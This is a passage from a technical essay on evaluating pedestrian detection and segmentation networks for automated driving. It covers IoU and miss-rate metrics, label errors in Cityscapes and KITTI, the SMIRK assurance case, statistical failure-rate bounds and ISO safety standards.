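| Within 12.5 m | 32 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The network had a mean IoU of 83.5% on Cityscapes, among the best at the time. It missed 5% or 41% of the pedestrians within 50 metres, depending on the threshold. The artificial images may have caused some of these misses.

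Brüggemann and colleagues conclude that most of the overlooked pedestrians were not relevant because they stood outside all three areas. That is reasonable for a first sorting, but the areas are placeholders and ignore the direction a pedestrian is walking. Someone just outside an area may step into it a second later. The one pedestrian within 12.5 metres whom the network missed completely is the most serious result in the table, because braking could no longer prevent a collision.

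### The price of finding more people

Counting overlooked people is not enough on its own, since a network that labelled every pixel "person" would overlook nobody at *t* = 0. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation*, measured both overlooked people and false detections on Volkswagen's own street scenes. They trained one network and turned its probabilities into labels in two ways. The usual rule picks the most probable class. The other first divides each probability by how often the class appeared at that place in the training images, which favours rare classes.

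Suppose a network gives a pixel a probability of 0.9 for road and 0.1 for person, and the training images showed road there 50% of the time and a person 0.2% of the time. The usual rule picks road because it has the higher probability. The second rule divides each probability by how often the class appeared there, which gives 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for road and 0.1/0.002 = 50 for person, so it picks person.

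| Result on 200 test images | Usual rule | Rule favouring rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 68.8% | 63.6% |
| IoU for people | 40.7% | 22.3% |
| Real person segments missed completely | 36% | 17% |
| Person segments predicted (368 were real) | 289 | 857 |

The usual rule gives a higher IoU, but the second rule misses fewer people. The second rule also predicts 857 segments for 368 real ones, so a car using it alone might brake for people who aren't there.

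In a companion paper, *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019), the group assigned a cost to each possible confusion and had the program choose the label with the lowest expected cost. For a Cityscapes network, they compared equal costs with costs that put the car's passengers first and costs that put other road users first. In the part of the image that usually shows the road, the network found 70.1% of person pixels with the passenger-first costs, and 93.9% of the pixels it labelled "person" were correct. These figures were 95.0% and 89.9% with equal costs, and 99.8% and 41.1% with the costs that put other road users first.

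According to the paper, picking the most probable class is already a value judgement, because it treats missing a person as no worse than detecting one who isn't there. This is a good reason to agree on how serious each error is before testing. Otherwise, a developer can lower either error rate by raising the other, without improving the network.

### Where the wrong pixels lie

Two hundred wrong pixels scattered along the edges of buildings are less dangerous than 200 together in the car's path. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, designed a check that takes this into account. Cheng and Liao worked at the car-parts maker DENSO, and Knoll at the Technical University of Munich. The check has three steps:

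1. Ignore errors outside a critical region. In their experiment, this region was at the bottom centre of the image and took up 70% of its height and 60% of its width.
2. Ignore an error on the border of an object if the network chose the class on the other side of the border. This assumes that the software planning the car's path keeps a sufficient distance from every object.
3. Slide square windows across the image. Report "unsafe" if, for any window at least *k*safe pixels wide,

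   wrong pixels in the window / *k*² ≥ *α*,

   where *k* is the width of the window.

They set *k*safe to 20 and *α* to 0.5. The smallest window should match the smallest object that matters at a given distance. If a camera's 1,080 rows cover 10 metres at a distance of 50 metres, each pixel covers about 0.93 cm and 20 pixels cover about 19 cm.

The program has to test more than the smallest window, because errors can be denser in a larger one. In the paper's example, no 2 by 2 window has more than one wrong pixel out of four, but a 3 by 3 window has four out of nine. To avoid trying every size, the program calculates the largest window that could fail. With 10,000 wrong pixels and *α* at 0.5, no window wider than 141 pixels can reach the limit. If the worst window of that size contains 1,000 errors, the program can skip to a width of 44.

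Cheng and colleagues show results for only two Cityscapes images. One failed the safety check with a pixel accuracy of 0.86, while the other passed with an accuracy of 0.84. These examples illustrate the idea, but they don't show that the check predicts dangerous driving.

### Two networks, three metrics

Suppose the near pedestrian is 30 pixels wide and 60 high, the distant one is 8 wide and 25 high, and both stand on the road within the critical region. Network A finds the near pedestrian and labels the distant one as road, as before. Network B finds the distant pedestrian but labels the lowest 20 rows of the near one as road. Neither makes any other error.

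| Metric | Network A | Network B | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU for people | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| People overlooked, with *t* = 0.25 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | B |
| Window check | safe | unsafe | A |

The window check passes A because a distant pedestrian is narrow. After the program ignores the pedestrian's border, a block of wrong pixels 6 wide and 23 high remains, which covers at most 30% of a 20 by 20 window. B's errors cover as much as 95% of a window that size. Cheng and colleagues mention that, for thin objects, testers can use windows four times as high as they are wide. With a window 6 pixels wide and 24 high, the check would also classify A as unsafe.

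The count of overlooked people also depends on the threshold *t*. B covers two thirds of the near pedestrian, so with *t* at 0.7 both networks would each be counted as overlooking one person. B is probably still safer here, because the car's software can react to someone whose legs are missing from the segmentation, while A gives it no sign of the distant pedestrian.

### Choices behind the word "detected"

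The threshold is only one of the choices that decide whether an object was detected. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) lists many others for object detectors, and most also apply to segmentation. In one example, a car's sensors detect only the rear end of a truck, which is the part that matters to a car driving behind it. A test that requires an IoU of 0.5, or box centres within two metres of each other, could still reject the match and count both a missed truck and a false detection.

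Testers also have to decide how much of a person must be visible before missing them is an error, whether one detection may match several people, and how large an object must be to count. In *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets*, Rottmann and Reese (2022) treat objects under 500 pixels as irrelevant. That limit is for two-megapixel images and corresponds to about 41 pixels in the 512 by 336 image, so the distant pedestrian would still count. If a tester applied the 500-pixel limit to the smaller image without converting it, the test would exclude that pedestrian and network A would have no recorded failures.

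Whether an error counts as a failure also depends on how long it lasts. At 50 km/h, a car recording 24 frames a second moves about 0.6 metres between frames. Missing a person in one frame may do no harm if the network finds them in the next, but if it misses them for a full second, the car travels 14 metres. Brüggemann and colleagues evaluated single images and left the duration of errors for later work.

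### Errors in the labels

Annotators disagree on 4% of pixels in Cityscapes, which limits how well any network can reliably score, and the limit is much lower for small objects. If a network outlines the near pedestrian one pixel too wide on every side, the IoU for that person is 1,800/1,984 = 0.91. For the distant pedestrian, the same error gives 200/270 = 0.74. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore fail the network on the distant pedestrian, even though two careful people might differ as much in drawing the outline. Before setting a threshold, a tester could have two people label the same small objects and calculate the IoU between their labels. A threshold above that IoU would mostly test how closely the network imitates one annotator.

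Some objects have no label. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) removed, changed and invented labels to train a network to find labelling errors. They reviewed its suggestions and those of an older method, and found 459 real errors in the 500 Cityscapes validation images. They say there may be more. *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model* (2023) found images where the annotators had left road, sky, a car or a pavement unlabelled. Cityscapes ignores unlabelled pixels in its scores, so a network can get that car completely wrong without lowering its score.

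Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people recheck four datasets for objects without a bounding box. In the original labels, 11.1% of the visible objects in the Cityscapes validation images had no box, and neither did 41.5% of those in KITTI, another driving dataset. The KITTI figure includes regions that its makers had deliberately left out. Many of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or in crowds. Relabelling reduced the share of objects without a box to 3.8% in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI.

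Missing labels can hide many failures, because networks probably struggle with the same objects that annotators overlook. Suppose 11.1% of people have no label, and a network misses 5% of the labelled people and half of the unlabelled ones. The measured miss rate is 5%, but the true rate is 0.889 × 5% + 0.111 × 50%, or about 10%. When the network does find an unlabelled person, the detection counts as a false positive.

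With the new labels, the average precision of YOLOv8, a common object detector, fell from 74.7% to 26.7% on KITTI and rose from 38.1% to 44.4% on Cityscapes. The paper's conclusion that the ranking of detectors stayed largely stable is fair for the everyday photographs in the study, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO moved from fourth of six to first. The networks trained on KITTI had probably learned which objects its annotators tended to skip.

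The number of label errors also depends on what counts as one. For KITTI pedestrians, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports errors amounting to between 4% and 76% of the original labels, depending on how tall a pedestrian must be to be included and how sure the new annotators were.

### Six months of weekly drives

Another sensor can supply labels without annotators. Zhou, Berrio and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Evaluation of Semantic Segmentation Robustness for Autonomous Driving*, used lidar, which measures distances with a laser and isn't affected by shadows. They drove an electric vehicle around the University of Sydney every week for six months. A program followed the lidar points outwards from the vehicle's path and marked the edge of the road where the angle between neighbouring points jumped. It then combined 25 scans and projected the road points onto the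 camera image. The score was

road accuracy = lidar road points that the network labelled road / all lidar road points.

This score measures only how much of the road the network recognised. A network that labelled every pixel as road, including every pedestrian, would score 100%. The study shows how light and place affect segmentation, but it can't show whether the network missed any pedestrians.

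After looking at many images, the researchers judged scores above 95% acceptable and scores below 85% a significant failure. On a drive with almost no shadows, many images scored above 98%. With moderate shadows, the most common scores were around 96%. With strong shadows, the scores formed two groups, one above 95% and a smaller one around 84%. An average would have hidden the second group, which came mostly from particular places, such as partly shaded stretches under trees. When the researchers plotted the scores on a map, the entrance and exit of an underground car park also stood out.

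They also compared two small networks, ENet and Bonnet. Bonnet had the higher mean IoU on Cityscapes, 68.4% against ENet's 66.8%. The table shows average road accuracy on four campus drives, after further training on local images.

| Drive | Conditions | ENet | Bonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Direct sunlight, strong shadows | 93.8% | 93.1% |
| 18 June | Good image quality, no shadows | 94.2% | 93.7% |
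| 10 July | Poor exposure, strong shadows | 91.2% | 92.7% |
| 17 July | Poor exposure, strong shadows | 90.1% | 90.4% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that Bonnet does better on bright days with strong shadows, but ENet scored higher on one of the three drives with strong shadows. Most of the differences are under one point, so four drives are too few to explain when each network is better. But as with PSPNet, the network that scored higher on Cityscapes didn't always score higher elsewhere. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, found on almost 400,000 artificially damaged images that more accurate networks were mostly also more robust. Both results can be true, since a general trend is a weak guide to which of two networks is more robust when their scores are less than two points apart.

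## What can test results contribute to the case for releasing a vehicle?

Before a company releases a vehicle, it has to argue that the vehicle's errors, including those its tests missed, are rare or harmless enough. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim about the vehicle and divides it into narrower ones until each is specific enough for a test or an inspection to support, though even a sound test may not fully support its claim.

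### One claim and its evidence

Take the claim that a network finds pedestrians well enough in its operational design domain. Complete public arguments for such a claim are rare. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. It uses an object detector rather than a segmentation network, but the argument would have the same structure for either. SMIRK works in four steps:

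1. A radar reports an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A detector checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there.
3. A filter rejects the image if the object looks too different from the training data, and a few simple rules check that the result is physically plausible.
4. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The researchers deliberately kept the operational design domain small. It covers only single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the University of York method they followed required 34 documents and data sets as evidence.

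They set numerical limits to make "well enough" testable, then tested SMIRK on 208,884 simulated images of a businesswoman, a child, a male road worker and some simple shapes. None of these three people appeared in the detector's training data. The table shows three of the limits.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
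| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, so SMIRK needs the filter. But the filter also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, and the table seems to support them. But with the filter, SMIRK fails the written requirement for five-frame sequences, which allows more than one miss in only 1% of them, not 3%.

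SMIRK also missed one of the three people, the road worker, more often than average. The filter discarded 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them showed the road worker. All three people moved through the same scripted scenes, so each should account for about 29,000 of the pedestrian images within that distance. SMIRK therefore missed the road worker in almost 9% of the road worker's images, which is above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues applied the limit separately to children, whom they considered the hardest group, but not to road workers. The training images included two men, one in casual clothes and one in a business suit, so the filter probably treated work clothes as unfamiliar.

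Partly hidden pedestrians are another gap. They appear in only 1,031 of the images, and SMIRK with its filter missed 226 of them, or 22%. The evidence that SMIRK avoids unnecessary braking is also weak, because the only other objects in these tests were cubes and pyramids, while a real country road has signposts, animals and scarecrows. As Borg and colleagues point out, nothing appears in their simulated scenes unless they put it there.

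The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the original one, namely that SMIRK usually detects a fully visible pedestrian in this simulator but is less reliable when the person is dressed for road work.

### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a network passes every test. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because the tests may have missed the failures by luck. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

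(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. If the company retrains the network to fix that failure, it has a new network, and the earlier passes no longer count towards *n* without a further argument.

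The bound assumes that the tests are independent and that the tester drew them at random from the conditions the vehicle will meet. Video frames are not independent, because a network that misses a person in one frame will often miss them in the next. In SMIRK's data, the detector without the filter missed 0.14% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would have contained more than one. The actual figure was 0.13%, about 70 times higher.

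Counting frames as tests therefore makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. The 202,712 pedestrian images came from 1,848 scripted scenarios, or about 110 images each. If the detector had found every pedestrian, 3/*n* would give a bound of 0.0015% for images but 0.16% for scenarios. Even the scenario bound is too optimistic, because the scenarios differ only in who is walking, how fast, and where they start and end, and the researchers chose these values from a grid instead of sampling them from real roads.

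Counting pixels would be even worse for a segmentation network. A separate drive or encounter with a pedestrian is a safer unit to count, although repeated drives along the same road can still resemble each other.

### Covering the operational design domain

A random sample of driving contains mostly ordinary conditions, so a company also has to look for situations that the sample lacks. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives an example for a stop-sign detector, with three or four levels each for rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how damaged it is. This makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins asks for data on every one that can occur.

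One image per combination would reveal obvious gaps but give little information about failure rates. If all the combinations were possible, showing a failure rate below 1% in each would take 300 independent passes per combination, or 518,400 in total. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 kinds of sign. They included too little heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic rain to some images.

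This kind of coverage is easier to act on than neuron coverage, because an engineer who learns that the tests contain no half-hidden signs in fog knows what to film next.

Deciding how finely to divide the domain is difficult. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) describes the domain with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can appear and their properties. For people, these properties might include age, sex and height. Each combination of properties defines a group of images. Ideally, the test result does not depend on which image the tester picks from a group. If it does, the group needs dividing further.

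The adult men in SMIRK's tests do not meet this condition. In an earlier round of testing, on a man in business-casual clothes, the filter raised the number of misses from 99 to 109. For the road worker, it raised them from 54 to 2,600 in about the same number of images. A tester who divided pedestrians only by age and sex would have put both men in one group, and might have tested only the man in business-casual clothes.

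Wiesbrock and Großmann also argue that test data should cover every combination and reflect how often each one occurs, so they add probabilities to the ontology. *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, by Heinzemann at Bosch, reviews existing test methods and concludes that this field needs several diverse test sets, each with a specific purpose. One set could be a random sample of drives for estimating the failure rate, and another could concentrate on rare combinations such as a road worker at dusk. Pooling the two without weights would distort the estimate, just as labelling only suspicious images does.

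### Evidence other than failure rates

The book that Fingscheidt and colleagues edited grew out of KI Absicherung, a publicly funded German project. Its 24 partners from industry and research set out to build a safety argument for learned perception in automated driving. Abrecht and colleagues ran their coverage experiments as part of the same project and found that high coverage can't show that test data are sufficient.

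In the book's chapter on assurance cases, Burton, Hellert and colleagues begin with a contract between the network and the rest of the vehicle. In their example, the network has to detect any pedestrian who is between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half hidden by other objects, and it has to place the bounding box to within 20 centimetres. If a parked car hides 60% of a child, the contract doesn't require the network to detect the child, so another part of the vehicle has to deal with the risk, for example by slowing down beside parked cars.

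Burton and colleagues consider it feasible to prove a failure rate by testing alone only for trivial systems. They therefore combine four kinds of evidence:

- measured failure rates
- tests for particular weaknesses, such as sensitivity to rain or sensor noise
- evidence that measures taken during development worked, such as the choice of training data
- evidence that protections in the moving vehicle work, such as a filter for unfamiliar images.

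This is a sensible response to the 3/*n* limit, but the four kinds can't be combined into a single number. Nobody can say how much a good result on sensor noise lowers the bound on missed pedestrians. Assessors have to judge that, and they may disagree. Each protection also needs its own tests because it can create a new problem while solving another, as SMIRK's filter did.

In the chapter's most practical example, the developers of a segmentation network plotted each pedestrian's IoU against the pedestrian's height in the image. Taller pedestrians mostly scored better, but a few scored badly, and many of those images showed cyclists. The developers could not have seen this pattern from the mean IoU alone. The chapter treats poor performance on cyclists as a hypothesis for further tests. The result could still change the assurance case, because a claim about "pedestrians" would need to specify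 whether it includes people on bicycles.

### What the standards and the law ask

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a programming error. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it. The rating determines how strict the development process must be. For SMIRK, the researchers rated a missed pedestrian as more severe than unnecessary braking, but easier to control because the driver can still brake.

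ISO 26262 requires structural coverage of program code. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) quotes the 2011 edition, which lists statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC. If coverage is too low, developers have to add tests or justify the gap. The paper suggests neuron coverage as a possible counterpart for neural networks, but the standard does not require it. The paper also notes that every failed software test is serious under ISO 26262 and needs careful assessment, whereas a neural network rarely gets through its test set without errors. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) counted 75 software techniques in the standard and found them clearly biased towards conventional programming languages.

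ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. A network that runs as designed but misses a pedestrian in a dark coat falls under this standard. Developers have to reduce the risk from known conditions that trigger such failures and search for unknown ones. According to Burton and colleagues, who worked from a draft of the standard, they also have to set a measurable acceptance criterion for each hazard. Developers choose the numerical values themselves, because the standard does not specify them.

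ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for AI components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that a company first has to decide which parts of its system remain under ISO 26262 alone and which need the newer document. For a learned component, the requirements that Hawkins lists include these:

- Developers trace each requirement on the data to a safety requirement.
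- Every test case has a criterion for passing or failing.
- Testers examine the component on its own, where possible, and again within the complete AI system.
- Developers report any part of the input space where the component falls short to the team responsible for the whole vehicle.

Hawkins's list of requirements does not include neuron coverage. The list isn't exhaustive, but it is unlikely to have left out a coverage target, because ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) says it does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. A general ISO/IEC technical report on testing AI (2020) has a section on neuron coverage, but that report is not a vehicle standard. A carmaker may include coverage figures in its assurance case, but it would have to argue for their relevance itself.

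*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a more important criticism of ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each AI component. The paper argues that no one has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in certain conditions but can prompt a person to take over. Without that step, a limit such as SMIRK's 7% has no clear connection to the number of people a car may injure. Borg and colleagues took several of their limits from earlier research on pedestrian detection, then checked in simulation that they were workable.

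These documents are still changing. ISO lists its AI document for revision, and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* describes a project that began in June 2026 to write a technical report on that subject. The first part of the next edition of ISO 26262 was still a working draft in March 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*. UL, a consultancy, forecast in *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would appear in 2027, with its software part adapted to machine learning.

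Authorities and courts may ask whether a company followed a standard, even though standards are not laws. In the European Union, an authority has to approve a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not mention neuron coverage and mostly leaves vehicles to this approval system. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI don't apply to vehicles directly, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes new approval rules for AI safety components.

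### When component errors become driving failures

A vehicle's perception network can make an error without causing a driving failure. Suppose a car approaches a stationary pedestrian at 70 km/h, and the radar alerts the system four seconds before impact, when the car is 78 metres away. On a dry road, braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 24 metres. If braking has no other delays, the network can miss the pedestrian for 2.8 seconds, or about 27 frames at SMIRK's rate of ten per second, and the car will still stop in time. If the pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, one or two missed frames can lead to a collision. An average miss rate counts all these frames equally, so metrics that account for distance and duration should predict driving failures better.

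A network can make an error without the vehicle failing. Most of the false detections that remained after SMIRK's filter came from children more than 80 metres away. In these cases, the detector had found the child but drawn a box that overlapped too little with the correct one, so braking would still have been the right response.

A car can also hit a pedestrian it has recognised immediately. Borg and colleagues ran 25 simulated scenarios in which a pedestrian was on a collision course. SMIRK recognised the pedestrian in the first possible frame every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second.

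The second result is odd, since the same brakes reduced the speed by almost 8 metres per second in the first case. The paper doesn't explain it. The radar may have raised the alarm too late. The researchers measured the detector's reaction time from that alarm, so their measurement would not include a delay in the radar. If so, a perfect pedestrian detector would have made no difference, and no test of the detector could have found the problem.

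SMIRK passed both scenarios because the written test criterion only required it to start braking. That criterion is reasonable for checking whether the parts work together, since some collisions are physically unavoidable, but meeting it doesn't show that the car is safe. Even 25 scenarios without a collision would leave an upper bound of about 11% on the collision rate, and that bound would hold only if the researchers had drawn the scenarios at random.

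Borg and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Haq and colleagues called for more testing of complete systems because tests of the model alone can't detect many safety violations. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* also treats problems between modules as a separate subject. For example, a planner might discard a correct detection, or the brakes might respond late. Studies that measure how well IoU or neuron coverage predicts collisions across many segmentation networks would help more, but they are hard to find.

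Such a study could run several segmentation networks in the same simulated car and compare their ranking on each metric with their ranking by collisions. It would also need to vary the planner, because a cautious planner that slows down whenever the scene is unclear could make a weak network look safe. That result might not hold for a faster car.

Testing the network separately is still worthwhile. It takes much less computation than simulating a drive for every image, and it can reveal a weakness, such as the one with road workers, before that weakness causes a collision. If SMIRK's 25 scenarios had contained no road workers, the complete car would have passed them despite this fault.

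### Segmentation in vehicles trained end to end

The survey describes the usual automated driving system as a chain of separate modules for sensing, perception, planning and control. In that design, segmentation produces an intermediate result that engineers can inspect. Some newer systems instead use an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into driving commands. This kind of network doesn't have to label each pixel, so there may be no segmentation to calculate an IoU from.

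Carmakers publish little about the networks in their current vehicles, so it's hard to know how many vehicles still depend on a separate segmentation network in 2026. Segmentation could remain useful even in cars that no longer rely on it for driving. Developers could train an end-to-end network to produce a label map as an extra output, or run a separate segmentation network alongside it as a check. They could also use a segmentation network outside the car to search recorded drives for rare scenes or to draft labels.

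In an assurance case, an extra output such as a label map needs careful interpretation, because it might show a pedestrian correctly while the part of the network that steers does not respond to them. A high IoU for people would then be accurate but irrelevant to the claim that the car avoids them.

A tester can use a metamorphic relation to check whether the network's driving plan depends on what it recognises. If a pedestrian stands in the car's path and the tester removes them from the scene, the planned speed or path should change. If neither changes, the network either didn't use what it had recognised or was responding to something else in the scene. The test doesn't need pixel labels, but the tester must realistically edit every frame from every camera, along with any radar or lidar data the car uses.
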